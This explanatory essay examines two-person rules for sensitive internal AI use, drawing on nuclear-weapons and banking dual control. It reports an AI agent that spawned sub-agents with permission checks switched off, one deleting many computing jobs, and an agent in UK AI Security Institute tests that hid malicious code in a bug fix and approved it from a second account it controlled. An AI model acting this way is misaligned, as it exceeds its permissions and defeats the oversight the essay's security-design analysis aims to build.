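# Two-person rules for the most sensitive internal uses of frontier AI models

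## What is a two-person rule, and which internal uses of AI models might need one?

A two-person rule prevents anyone from completing a given action without the participation or consent of a second authorised person. Banks use such rules for vaults and large payments, and air forces use them for nuclear launch keys. At a company that builds frontier AI models (the most capable models of their time), a biologist on the safety team might want to learn how much a new model could help someone grow a dangerous pathogen. The public version would refuse to answer her, so she would request a version trained not to refuse. The software would hold her request and notify a colleague, who would see her name, the model, her purpose and how long she wanted it for. Her session would open only if he agreed.

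She is the requester and he is the approver. The hold would also stop a thief who had her password, and it would give the biologist a chance to correct herself if she had picked the wrong model from a menu, so it does not imply that the company suspects her. Few AI developers have published rules like this for their own staff, so most of the evidence on whether they should have them comes from older fields, where the rules protect warheads or payments.

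### Four forms of the rule

A two-person rule prevents any one person from reaching an asset alone, as Pedersen (2017) explained in *Two-Person Control*, a history of the practice written at the US weapons laboratory Sandia. He distinguished engineered versions, in which hardware or software makes the second person hard to bypass, from human versions, which depend on people following a procedure. A handbook instruction to consult a colleague is a human version. A server that will not load the model until the colleague approves is an engineered version, which is much harder for a hurried or dishonest researcher to skip.

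The strictest form requires both people to be present throughout. The biologist's colleague would share her session and read each question and answer as it appeared. He could end the session if her questions shifted from measuring the model's knowledge to planning an experiment. This only works if he knows enough biology to notice the shift, and it takes two people's time to do one person's task.

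Prior approval takes less of the approver's time, since he only has to read a description of the task and agree or decline. This stops requests that have no good reason behind them, and some that the requester abandons when he tries to write the reason down. It does little to control what the requester does after approval. A researcher with permission to test a model on vaccine strains can go on to ask about something else, unless the software also limits the session to the approved task.

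A third arrangement splits a secret between two holders. For example, each knows half of a vault combination or keeps one of two keys. To split a digital key K, a computer generates a random string A of the same length, gives A to one holder, and gives the other B = K ⊕ A, where ⊕ means comparing the strings bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ and 0 wherever they match. Applying ⊕ to A and B gives K back. Either string alone carries no information about K, so a thief needs both, and the protection does not depend on anyone's judgement.

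A split secret defeats one person acting alone but does much less against anyone who can put pressure on both holders. In 1983 robbers at the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow poured flammable liquid over the two guards who each knew part of the vault combination, and stole three tons of gold. An employee who was in on the plan had told them which guards to threaten. Pedersen compared this with the Northern Bank robbery in Belfast in 2004, in which a gang seized the families of two bank officials with vault keys and made the men help steal £26.5 million. Splitting access also suits some AI assets better than others. A company can lock up model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because they are files. Splitting access helps less with hazardous conversations, where the danger lies in what someone asks after getting access.

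Review after the fact is the weakest form, and strictly speaking it isn't a two-person rule, because the action is over before the second person sees it. Companies like it because it slows nobody down. It can deter people who know that someone will read the log, and it can interrupt a slow project. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in its February 2026 risk report that a non-expert making a biological weapon would probably need dozens of queries over weeks or months, though it was not confident that shorter help would be useless. If that is right, a weekly review of the logs might catch such a person partway through, but it would come too late to stop someone who copied the model's weights between reviews.

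Reviewers also need a record of what the AI did. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, recounts an incident from the company's later report. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company was not logging that employee's use of AI. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks switched off, and people found out only because one of these deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes that the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because no monitoring record exists.

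### Why developers run models internally and without safeguards

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, put internal deployment on the policy agenda in 2025 with *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). The paper defined internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use exclusively by the organisation that develops it. Every new model starts out this way because staff have to test it before release. Stix and colleagues also saw a commercial incentive to keep models internal. AI researchers are a company's scarcest labour, so a model that can do part of their work may be worth more used internally than sold, and a company that speeds up its research this way can use the gain to get further ahead of its competitors. They expected that some of the strongest systems would never be released.

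Events have partly confirmed this. Anthropic staff had access to Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before the public heard of it, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. In August 2026 the company disclosed another model, apparently more powerful than the best it then sold, which it did not plan to release outside the company, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic first gave that model a limited internal release, in places with better controls. The blogger thezvi welcomed this precaution in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

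Some of this internal use involves models without their usual protections. A public model normally has at least two: its developer has trained it to refuse dangerous requests, and separate programs called classifiers read the conversation and block dangerous content. To make a safeguard-free model, the developer trains it not to refuse (a "helpful-only" model), switches off the classifiers, or does both. It matters which protections are missing, because a working classifier still blocks much of the dangerous content that a helpful-only model produces.

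Developers keep versions of their models that refuse less because they cannot otherwise measure what the models can do. If a model declines every question about viruses, testers cannot tell how much virology it knows, or what a thief could extract after removing the refusals. Anthropic therefore makes a reduced-refusal variant of each production model it tests. In one of its trials, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average against an expert rubric, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, although every plan still contained critical failures. Opus 4 dates from 2025, and models have become far more capable since. Anthropic also uses these variants to write examples of harmful text for training classifiers, and to play knowledgeable, ill-intentioned users when it tests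 other models. Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, need them for similar reasons.

The reduced-refusal variant of Claude Opus 4.6 refused almost no requests, even in many cases where its written instructions told it to refuse. So a company cannot count on written instructions to restore the missing protection. It needs controls outside the model, and one of the few available is deciding who may open a session.

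Internal use can be more dangerous than public use because the model may be stronger than anything on sale and have fewer protections. Staff may also connect it to the company's own code and computing clusters, which no customer can do, and outsiders cannot see what happens. Stix and colleagues conceded that very little public information exists about internal deployments, so their account of the risk is largely a forecast. An important counterpoint is that a public product has millions of anonymous users, while a developer employs a limited number of people whom it has interviewed and can dismiss.

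That reassurance holds only while few people count as internal. From May 2025 to April 2026, a software flag meant for internal use switched off Anthropic's biological classifiers for the contractors who rate its models' answers. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) that the flag covered roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, often lightly. The flag also stopped the system from recording what the classifiers would have caught. When Anthropic later searched the stored transcripts, it found no clearly concerning misuse.

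### Which actions are candidates

The plausible candidates for a two-person rule are actions that one employee can take quickly and that nobody can easily undo. Most internal use doesn't need one. For example, an engineer who asks an ordinary model to tidy some code can do little that a customer couldn't.

Putting hazardous questions to a model without safeguards is the clearest case for a two-person rule, because no one can take back an answer once someone has read it. Granting an exemption from classifiers is a close second, because one decision gives standing permission. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it vets exempted customers by hand. They included a life sciences company entitled to as many as 10,000 exemptions and a few hundred other users. Since November 2025, it has granted exemptions at large organisations to named individuals rather than to the whole organisation. That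 process is for customers, but an exempted employee has the same power as an exempted customer.

Access to model weights is the most familiar candidate for a two-person rule, since anyone who holds the weights can run the model indefinitely without the developer's protections. Anthropic already requires a second employee to approve this access. Launching a large agent run is another candidate. In an agent run, one or many AI agents act on computer systems for hours or days with little human involvement, so a careless instruction can lead to thousands of actions before anyone checks.

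Switching off monitoring is easy to overlook because it harms nobody directly, but it removes the record that every later review depends on. People can still have good reasons to do it. In February 2026, an automated monitor sampled the coding work that more than 90% of Anthropic employees did with Claude. A small minority had opted out, some because they handled user data that needed more privacy than the monitor could yet provide. Banning opt-outs would have blocked legitimate work. Requiring a second person's consent, with an expiry date, would at least have ensured that someone else knew where the gaps were.

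Stix and colleagues recommended tiers of internal access based on necessity and, potentially, security clearance. These tiers would limit who may use a dangerous model. A two-person rule would fit in the top tier, where it would also prevent people with access from using the model alone.

### Insiders, stolen accounts and mistakes

An early version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* listed misuse by "compromised or malicious" internal users as a deployment risk. Compromised users and malicious users are different problems, and honest mistakes are a third problem.

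A malicious insider has real credentials, knows the controls and can write a convincing reason for almost anything. A two-person rule forces such a person to either recruit the approver or deceive them. Recruitment is harder if the company picks the approver. Suppose that one employee in a thousand would willingly misuse a safeguard-free model, independently of the others. If the company assigns approvers at random, a malicious requester has a one in a thousand chance of getting a willing accomplice. If the requester can choose among 500 colleagues, the chance that at least one of them would go along is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%, though the requester still has to find that colleague without being reported. Deception is easier than recruitment, and only an approver who understands the work can prevent it. The rule would fill a gap in existing security, since in February 2026 Anthropic placed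 sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have or can request access to the systems that process its weights, outside the range of attackers its security was built to stop.

The rule looks strongest against stolen accounts. The thief needs a second account as well, and the approver does not have to judge any science, because a phone call to ask "did you send this?" is enough. But a stolen access key may reach the model without passing through the screen where approvals happen. The Next Web reported that in the spring of 2026, contractors at Anthropic's vendors obtained such a key, which for about two weeks gave access to Mythos Preview running without biological classifiers that block requests. The rule therefore has to apply to every request to the model, whatever route it takes.

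The other weakness is that one person or AI agent may control both accounts. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing models' hacking abilities with safeguards removed when one agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It hid the code inside a genuine bug fix and then, according to ai.rud.is, used a second account it controlled to approve the change.

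A requester who makes an honest mistake shares the approver's goals and will answer questions truthfully, so a second look takes little effort and is often useful. It helps only if the error is visible in the request. In the case of the deleted jobs, the problem came from old instructions that switched off permission checks, and an approver reading "open-ended task on the cluster" would probably have agreed. Software may catch this kind of mistake better than a colleague can. After several incidents in the summer of 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than intended.

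### When the requester is the boss

A two-person rule works only if the approver can refuse. If the chief executive wants an unmonitored session with the company's strongest model, the person whose approval the software requires probably works for the chief executive. If that person can't safely refuse, their approval adds little more than a name to the log. Stix and colleagues warned that a company automating its own research could accumulate power undetected, to the point of disrupting democratic institutions. Whoever runs the company is best placed to direct that. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic now recommends that the industry guard against insiders up to and including the CEO.

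A company could choose an approver from outside the management line, such as a board member, or from an outside body with no stake in the product schedule. That approver could refuse more safely, but would know less about the work and answer more slowly. A leader could still get around the approver, in a way an ordinary employee could not, by ordering an engineer to change the approval software or shorten the list of actions that need approval. The two-person rule would have to apply to those changes too, and at least one of the people who approve them would have to be someone the leader cannot dismiss.

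## How does the nuclear two-person rule work, and where has it failed?

The United States has applied a two-person rule to its nuclear weapons since at least 1962, and its regulations specify in detail who may act as the second person. Pedersen traced the idea to businesses that wanted to protect money, nearly a century before physicists first split the atom.

Officials applied the two-person rule to nuclear weapons because they feared what one unstable airman could do. Iklé (1958), writing at RAND, a think tank that advised the Air Force, proposed putting locks on the weapons themselves in *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*. The blog post *Nuclear Explosion* quotes a recollection, apparently Iklé's own, that one man alone could have triggered a detonation in those years, and that the study also recommended keeping two people in charge of critical controls.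 The earliest official evidence that Pedersen found is a memorandum that President Kennedy issued on June 6, 1962. In an attachment, his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed guarding against "an individual psychotic" as the first purpose of coded locks on weapons that NATO forces operated.

Some early locks enforced the rule by splitting the combination between two people. On one five-digit lock that Pedersen described, one man set the first two digits, another set the last two, and both knew the middle digit. Each man therefore had only 100 of the 100,000 possible combinations left to try. If nothing limited his attempts, a man alone with the weapon could have tried them all fairly quickly, so the lock still depended on someone watching him.

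### What the second person must be able to do

The Department of Energy, which builds and dismantles US warheads, calls its rule the "two-person concept". An older department order, *Two-Person Concept for Nuclear Explosive Operations*, requires at least two authorised people to be present during any operation that gives access to a nuclear explosive. Each must have technical knowledge of the task and be in a position to detect a wrong or unauthorised act.

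Authorisation prevents a technician from bringing in a friend as the second person, since both must have passed the department's screening. Technical knowledge matters because a guard who has never seen a warhead opened could mistake sabotage for routine maintenance. Pedersen considered the requirement to be able to detect a wrong act a major development, because an earlier report for the Navy had not included it. Position matters because an expert in the next room, or facing the other way, can't detect a wrong act.

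Under the Energy Department's test of position, approving a session with a safeguard-free model in advance would not be enough, however expert the approver. The second person would have to share the session.

The U.S. Air Force, which keeps the land-based missiles and the bombers, has added conditions that block some less obvious ways around the rule. Under its *DAFI91-101* (2020), two people who hold only interim certification cannot form a team. The person controlling entry to a restricted area cannot count as the partner of someone inside it. A visitor without certification needs two escorts. Team members must step in to stop a wrong act and report it. They must also report any case in which a lone person had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if nothing happened. They may break the rule in an emergency that immediately threatens people or the weapon, but a war exercise does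 not count as an emergency, and they must report the breach afterwards.

The U.S. Air Force now claims less for the two-person rule than it did in 2013. That year, its *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* described a rule designed to ensure that a lone individual "cannot" perform a wrong act. The 2020 text aims to "minimize and detect" the opportunities for such an act.

### How a crew launches a Minuteman missile

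Two officers in an underground launch control centre watch over a group of Minuteman missiles, which stand in silos some distance away. The National Park Service's *Missileers* describes the Cold War launch procedure, which began when a coded order arrived by radio. Both officers had to agree that the order was authentic before they opened a red metal box that held two launch keys. Each officer had put a personal padlock on the box at the start of the shift, so neither could reach the keys alone.

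The officers strap themselves into their seats, and the deputy sets a row of switches that arm the missiles. In later years the crew also had to enter an unlock code that came from outside. Both officers turn their keys at the same moment, on the commander's count. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* puts the two key switches 12 feet apart, too far for one person to reach both.

Even then, the crew has cast only one vote, and a launch requires a second from another launch control centre or an airborne command post. In *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article on the current missile, the Minuteman III, Wiese describes much the same arrangement. The crew must turn a key and three other switches simultaneously, and two separate crews must vote to launch. A rogue officer would therefore need to recruit a partner and then a second crew at another site.

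The system also has to work when the president orders a launch. Wiese reported that several crews together can override a crew that tries to block an authorised launch, and that an aircraft can launch the missiles if all the crews on the ground are compromised. One officer's refusal therefore withholds one centre's vote but does not necessarily stop the missiles. An AI company has little need for these overrides. If an approver declines a virology test, the test can usually wait, so the company can let a single refusal block it.

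As of 1987, US submarine missiles still had no coded locks because a launch needed so many of the crew, according to a Brookings Institution study that Pedersen summarised. Two teams of officers verified a launch order, and crew members outside the launch sequence held the keys until then. The whole crew also heard an announcement that an order had arrived, which would have made a secret launch very hard.

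### Screening, sealed doors and drills

A two-person rule adds little protection if both people are unreliable, so the armed forces screen everyone who works with nuclear weapons and keep assessing them afterwards. The military's Personnel Reliability Program checks whether people are mentally, physically and personally fit for nuclear duty. Wiese wrote that it looks both for people who might launch without an order and for people who might not turn their keys when ordered. The U.S. Air Force requires staff to report their own medical or other problems that could affect their reliability, and to identify unreliable colleagues immediately.

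Screening staff reduces risk more under a two-person rule than when one person can act alone. If screening halves the share of people who would willingly do wrong, the chance that a randomly chosen pair contains two of them falls to a quarter of what it was. This holds only if wrongdoers cannot choose their own partners.

The Air Force marks places that no one may enter alone as "no-lone zones". It posts the signs only inside the entrance, so that outsiders can't use them to find the zone. When a maintenance team needs to secure a door in a launch centre, the door gets two combination locks, and nobody may know both combinations. In one version of the procedure, the team also closes the door with a numbered seal and checks the number with an office elsewhere. If two people on site conspired to open the door, they would still have to explain the broken seal to someone outside the conspiracy.

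Missile crews train every month to keep the steps familiar, because they never carry out the real task. The training includes three days each on war orders, the weapon system and codes.

### Where it has failed

On August 30, 2007, a B-52 bomber flew six nuclear warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana. The crews thought they were moving cruise missiles without warheads. Nobody noticed the weapons were missing for more than 36 hours, according to the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee in *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008).

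The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) found that the mistake began when staff changed which missiles were to go but the documents for the day's work still listed the original ones. One group of six missiles on the old list still had its warheads. Four groups should have caught this before take-off. The first, the crew that opened the storage building, should have spent about 45 minutes checking every weapon before anyone did anything else, but crews routinely hitched up the trailer during the check to save time. The next three groups did not follow the procedure either. An officer on the bomber inspected only one of the two racks of missiles, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* noted that it was the one without warheads. The loaded bomber then stood at Barksdale for nine hours before a crew there followed the procedure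 and found the warheads.

The checks had weakened over years without inspectors noticing. Crews had once used placards and orange cones to mark missiles without warheads, but by 2007 Minot was using a single sheet of paper. The Air Force had stopped requiring a signed form listing serial numbers each time bomber weapons changed hands, although it kept the form for the warheads of land-based missiles. Some of the other crews the board talked to did not think that an instruction to "verify" the payload meant physically looking at it.

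No one at Minot was acting alone or trying to do harm. The checks failed together because the crews shared a false belief about what they were handling. Suppose each of four checks misses a live warhead one time in ten. If the checks are independent, all four miss it once in 10,000 times. But if a shared belief leads everyone to skip their checks one time in a hundred, the overall failure rate rises to about one in a hundred. When two people trust the same document, the second adds much less protection than an independent check would. An approver at an AI company could fail in the same way if their only information is the requester's own description of the task.

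The Air Force removed seven leaders from their posts and temporarily barred 90 people from nuclear duties. In January 2008 it issued handling rules that Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lesson Learned* described as substantially revised.

Missile crews later broke the rules in smaller ways. CBS News' *4 Air Force officers punished for breaking nukes rules* (2013) reported that the Air Force punished four officers that year over two incidents in which one of a pair slept while the blast door of their launch centre was open. One officer may sleep during the 24-hour shift, but only while the door is shut and no one else is inside. FOX 13's *Missile doors left open while Air Force nuclear officer slept* (2013) reported that at Minot that April, an officer opened the door to collect a food delivery from the site's chef. The Air Force docked that officer $2,246 a month for two months. The other officer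 admitted to doing something similar "on a few occasions".

The second incident, at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana in May, better illustrates the limits of pairing. An officer who had been asleep lied about the open door, but later confessed and said her crew commander had encouraged her to lie, the Associated Press reported. The commander was best placed to report the breach but also had the most to lose from a report. Two people who spend whole days together, one senior to the other, can easily come to protect each other over something minor. Neither case shows that a crew would collude over a launch, which would be far more serious and would need a second crew.

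Other lapses cast doubt on whether crews knew their work well enough to catch a partner's error. The Air Force took away 17 officers' authority to control missiles after a March 2013 inspection at Minot gave the unit the equivalent of a D for its launch skills (Burns, 2013, *Citing 'rot' in ranks, Air Force sidelines 17 ICBM officers*). In January 2014, the Air Force disclosed that launch officers at Malmstrom had cheated on their proficiency tests. If officers share the answers, a passing mark no longer shows that the second person understands the task.

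### Can adding people reduce security?

After September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at US nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could backfire in three ways. Any new guard might be working with the attackers. Guards might relax because they expect a colleague to act, which he called social shirking. And an organisation that feels safer might take bigger risks.

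The nuclear security scholar Matthew Bunn agreed that planners should not treat guards like spare machine parts, but disputed the numbers. In Sagan's example of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replaced the subtraction with multiplication, so that each addition leaves every guard with 85% or 95% of their previous effectiveness. If any one of n guards can stop an attack, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the force succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. That formula gives these results:

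| Guards | Sagan: subtract 15 points | Bunn: multiply by 0.85 | Bunn: multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The second guard helps in every column, including Sagan's. If one guard alone is 75% effective, adding a second does harm only if each person's effectiveness drops below 50%, because 1 − (1 − 0.5)² is exactly 75%. The shirking argument therefore counts more against long chains of approvers than against a single approver. It could still apply to a single approver if the requester becomes careless because someone else will check, and the approver becomes careless because the requester is an expert. The formula also assumes that people fail independently, which was not the case at Minot.

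Bunn pointed out that a larger force can keep two people at every post where a lone insider could cause a catastrophe, which a small one can't. Russia's nuclear weapons guards, he noted, use a three-person rule. He also stressed that no public data existed on how much guards shirk, and suggested collecting some from the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage. A later simulation by Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, but a simulation cannot measure how strong they are among real guards. Sagan said at a Stanford event, recorded in CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), that the exchange had made him and Bunn realise how little good empirical work on insiders existed.

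### The dispute over civilian nuclear material

The Energy Department has applied a two-person rule at its own facilities for decades, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian nuclear sites, did not have a comprehensive one as of 2013. In 2011 its staff proposed a rule for facilities that handle material usable in weapons, and for some less sensitive sites such as uranium enrichment plants. The proposal would have required two qualified people to be present whenever anyone moved material, sealed a container or took an inventory. The staff estimated the cost at $165,000 for the three most sensitive facilities and about $550,000 for eight others (Lyman, 2013, *The NRC and Nuclear Terrorism*).

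The companies objected to the rule's potential impact, and two commissioners questioned its value. The commission approved publishing the draft, but in 2013 it reversed itself and demanded a cost-benefit analysis of the two-person provision. The staff postponed that provision so the rest of the package could go ahead.

Lyman, an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists who supported the rule, argued that no sensible analysis could quantify the benefit of preventing the theft of enough material for a bomb. The arithmetic partly supports him. If such a theft would cost society $10 billion, a $165,000 rule would pay for itself by reducing the chance of a theft by about 1 in 60,000. No one can measure a change that small, so a regulator that insists on measured benefits will probably never adopt the rule. But the commissioners' worry was also reasonable, because the same argument could justify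 almost any precaution against a large enough disaster. An AI developer would face the same problem, because it can measure how long approvals take but not how many catastrophes they prevent.

### The president is outside the rule

Only the president can authorise the use of US nuclear weapons. *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, from The President and the Bomb, explains that no one else holds a formal veto, although an officer might still disobey. The Soviet Union instead gave this authority to a committee, the Politburo.

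The officers in the launch centre check whether an order is authentic, not whether it is wise. The Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering after he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. Defenders of this arrangement usually argue that a president might have only minutes to respond to an incoming attack, and that a second decision-maker might be dead or out of reach. That argument doesn't apply to an AI company, whose chief executive is unlikely ever to need an unmonitored session with a dangerous model within minutes. A company that copied the nuclear system exactly would catch an impostor giving orders in the chief executive's name but would not stop the chief executive from giving harmful ones.

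### Which of these conditions AI research shares

The nuclear rule is workable because it covers rare actions that follow a script. The second person can compare each step with a checklist written in advance. Even at Minot the procedure was sound, and the Barksdale crew found the warheads by following it. Because the actions are rare, the rule adds little work, but crews also go for years without catching anything, which makes it hard to stay alert.

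Some actions at an AI company are similar. Copying model weights to a new location should be rare, and an approver can check the destination and recipient against a list. Switching off monitoring for a project is also a discrete step that an approver can check against a written policy.

Research with a safeguard-free model is much less like a missile launch. It may be someone's daily work, and a researcher testing what a model knows about viruses chooses each question in light of the last answer. No one can write the correct sequence beforehand, so the approver has to judge whether each question is reasonable without a checklist. A large agent run falls between the two. The command that starts it can follow a template, and a second person can check the permissions and the spending limit. But the agents then choose their own steps, so the approver consents to the run without having seen any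 of them.

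## How does dual control work in finance, and where has it failed?

Banks use a two-person rule, called dual control, maker-checker or the four-eyes principle, in which one employee enters a transaction and another releases it. Because banks apply it to work that goes on all day, their rule is a closer model for AI research than the one for launching missiles.

Dual control grew partly out of a fear of lawsuits. In 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association advised companies that rented out safe deposit boxes to open and close their vaults in front of two people, and never to keep a key to a rented box. Pedersen concluded that the committee cared mainly about liability. If no employee could open a box alone, the company could better defend itself against a customer who claimed that jewellery had vanished from hers. A second person could likewise help clear a researcher wrongly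 suspected of misusing a model.

### One payment from entry to release

Suppose a manufacturer asks its bank to wire $4 million to a new supplier abroad. The clerk who receives the request must check that it is genuine, so he looks up who may order payments for the manufacturer and calls one of them. He then enters the amount, the supplier's bank and the account number, but he cannot send the money.

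A colleague opens the entry under her own login and compares it with the manufacturer's original instruction. If she looked only at what the clerk had typed, she could not tell that he had miscopied the account number.

FDIC's *Wire Transfers* (2025), a guide for examiners at the US agency that insures bank deposits, describes the controls the bank should have around these two people. Whoever grants access to the payment system should not be able to send money through it, since an administrator could otherwise create an account for a fictitious colleague and use it to approve her own payments. Nobody authorised to send wires should have more than one set of credentials. The AI agent that approved its own malicious code from a second account in the UK AI Security Institute's tests exploited this kind of gap. The software can also restrict when staff enter payments and which countries money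 can go to, and a new payee like this supplier should trigger extra steps. Another FDIC checklist has examiners ask whether the bank does more than compare signatures on written requests, and whether its record of authorised signers is current.

The FDIC does not set the amount at which a further signature is required. Each bank sets dollar limits for the staff who enter and approve payments, and examiners check that the software's settings match the bank's policy. If a bank let the colleague release up to $1 million alone, the $4 million would also need a senior manager's approval.

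All of this has to happen before a payment is released, because Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments, settles each one immediately and irrevocably. A single payment can be as large as one cent less than $1 billion. Afterwards, someone reconciles the accounts by comparing the bank's own list of payments with another record. The FDIC wants that record to come from a different system, because a person who had falsified one system's records could have falsified every report drawn from it.

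### Compulsory leave

US supervisors also expect staff in sensitive jobs to stay away from work for at least two consecutive weeks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996). The reasoning is that most embezzlement has to be continually concealed. A clerk who has stolen from one account may have to keep moving money from others to hide the shortfall, which becomes visible when he is away.

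The two-week absence works only if someone else takes over the absent person's duties, so the Federal Reserve asks banks to have another employee process that person's daily business, to cut off their remote access, and to stop colleagues from carrying out instructions they send in. The absence must also last long enough for all pending transactions to clear. Managers may grant exceptions but must document them and tell the internal auditors. Smaller banks can rotate people between jobs instead.

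### How banks make it affordable

Fully checking every payment would be expensive, so banks focus mostly on the large and unusual ones. If a bank sent 1,000 payments a day and a careful second look took six minutes, checking them all would take 100 hours of staff time a day. If 50 of those payments exceeded $100,000, checking only those would take five hours.

People can evade a threshold by staying just below it. A dishonest clerk at this bank could send $1 million in eleven payments of about $91,000 without a second person's approval, so the bank would also need a limit on his daily total.

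Pre-approved limits let a credit officer decide once, at an earlier and quieter time, how much a customer may send. Software then enforces the limit. Templates also move some of the checking earlier for recurring payments. If a company pays the same landlord every month, the bank can store the landlord's account details in a template that needs separate approval to change, so the checker only has to verify the amount and date. Auditors can later sample the small payments that received less scrutiny.

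Small institutions struggle to separate duties because they have few employees. NCUA's *Wire Transfer Internal Controls*, which examiners of US credit unions use, describes having different people initiate and approve a transfer as the practice at credit unions with many employees. The FDIC tells its examiners to look for compensating controls where a bank has too few people to separate every duty. An AI developer may have the same problem despite its many employees, because perhaps only a handful of them could judge a question about virology.

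### Barings: one man on both sides

Nick Leeson ran the Singapore futures office of Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old. He was head trader and also controlled the back office, which processed his trades. Barings allowed him to make low-risk trades that exploited small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges. Instead he bet heavily on the direction of Japanese share and bond prices and hid his losses in a secret account numbered 88888.

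At Barings, the back office that should have provided a second check on Leeson's trades reported to him. He could alter the number and details of his trades after making them, according to the summary of the official British inquiry in the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). The staff who handled the secret account's paperwork worked for him, and The Independent reported that he told them to shred one copy and give him the other.

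London also had a chance to stop him, because it supplied the cash. The Chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, told Parliament that head office had sent the money without independently checking that the requests were valid (Hansard, 1995). Managers seem to have believed they were lending more than £300 million to clients who had put up only about £31 million in collateral. Just before the bank collapsed, the money advanced to Singapore was twice the group's capital.

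In August 1994 Barings' internal auditors reviewed the Singapore office and recommended taking the back office away from Leeson, but the bank did not do so. At the end of December his hidden losses were a little over £200 million against recorded capital of about £350 million, a loss Barings might have survived. The losses then grew quickly, with a quarter of the gross losses coming on a single day. By 27 February 1995 they had reached £827 million, and closing out his positions brought the total to £927 million.

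Barings also shows why supervisors like compulsory leave. In January 1995, seven weeks before the collapse, the Singapore exchange asked about a $100 million shortfall in account 88888. Leeson was away, and nobody else could explain it, according to The Independent's *Bank's report on Barings to slate senior managers*. His absence exposed the problem, but nobody with the authority to stop him pursued it in time.

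The equivalent at an AI company would be a researcher who uses a safeguard-free model and also administers its logs, or a team lead whose approver is a junior member of the same team. It is easy to write rules against both, but Barings also had the right written recommendation and did not follow it.

### Citibank: three people with the same misunderstanding

In August 2020 Citibank meant to pay about $7.8 million in interest to companies that had lent to Revlon, the cosmetics maker. It sent them almost $900 million, most of it the bank's own money, because the payment included the full principal of the loan.

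Citibank's procedure went beyond dual control by requiring three people: a maker and a checker, who worked for a contractor in India, and a senior manager at the bank in Delaware. In his February 2021 ruling, the trial judge, Jesse Furman, explained what went wrong. The loan software could handle this unusual transaction only by treating the whole loan as if Revlon were repaying it. To keep the principal inside the bank, staff had to redirect it to an internal account by filling in three fields. They filled in only the one labelled "principal", which all three people thought was enough. The software warned them that money was about to leave the bank, but the warning did not state how much, and they expected the interest to leave.

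The manager looked at the entry and believed it was correct, and nobody was obviously lazy or dishonest. A fourth approver with the same training would probably have agreed, for the same reason that the crews at Minot kept passing live warheads along. A different kind of check would have helped, such as a screen that showed the total leaving the bank next to the $7.8 million that staff intended to send. Similarly, the approver of an agent run could look at a plain list of what the agents will be able to access, generated by the system that grants the permissions, instead of the settings that the requester typed.

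Citibank noticed the error the next day and asked for its money back. Lenders returned about $385 million, but a group of investment managers kept more than $500 million, and Furman ruled that they could. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit overturned his ruling in September 2022 (*Citibank v. Brigade*, 2022; summarised by the law firm Choate, 2022). That December, Citibank reached settlements with all ten lenders still in the dispute, according to Law360's running record of the case, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020). Recovery took more than two years, but the money could still be returned, and Citibank could ask a court to order it.

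### Bangladesh Bank: one intruder with several people's credentials

On 4 February 2016 hackers tried to steal about $951 million from Bangladesh's central bank. They had broken into its network and used staff credentials to order the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to move money out of the central bank's account there. They sent the orders over SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to send each other payment instructions. The U.S. Department of Justice later charged a North Korean programmer over this and other attacks (*North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*).

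Dual control does little against an intruder who can log in as both people, or a thief who can copy both keys. In 1855 a gang stole gold from safes on a train between London and Folkestone. The safes took two keys to open, and the railway kept one at each end of the line. According to Pedersen, an accomplice on the railway's staff supplied a wax impression of the London key, and the gang's leader made his own impression of the Folkestone key, which an employee kept in an unlocked cupboard.

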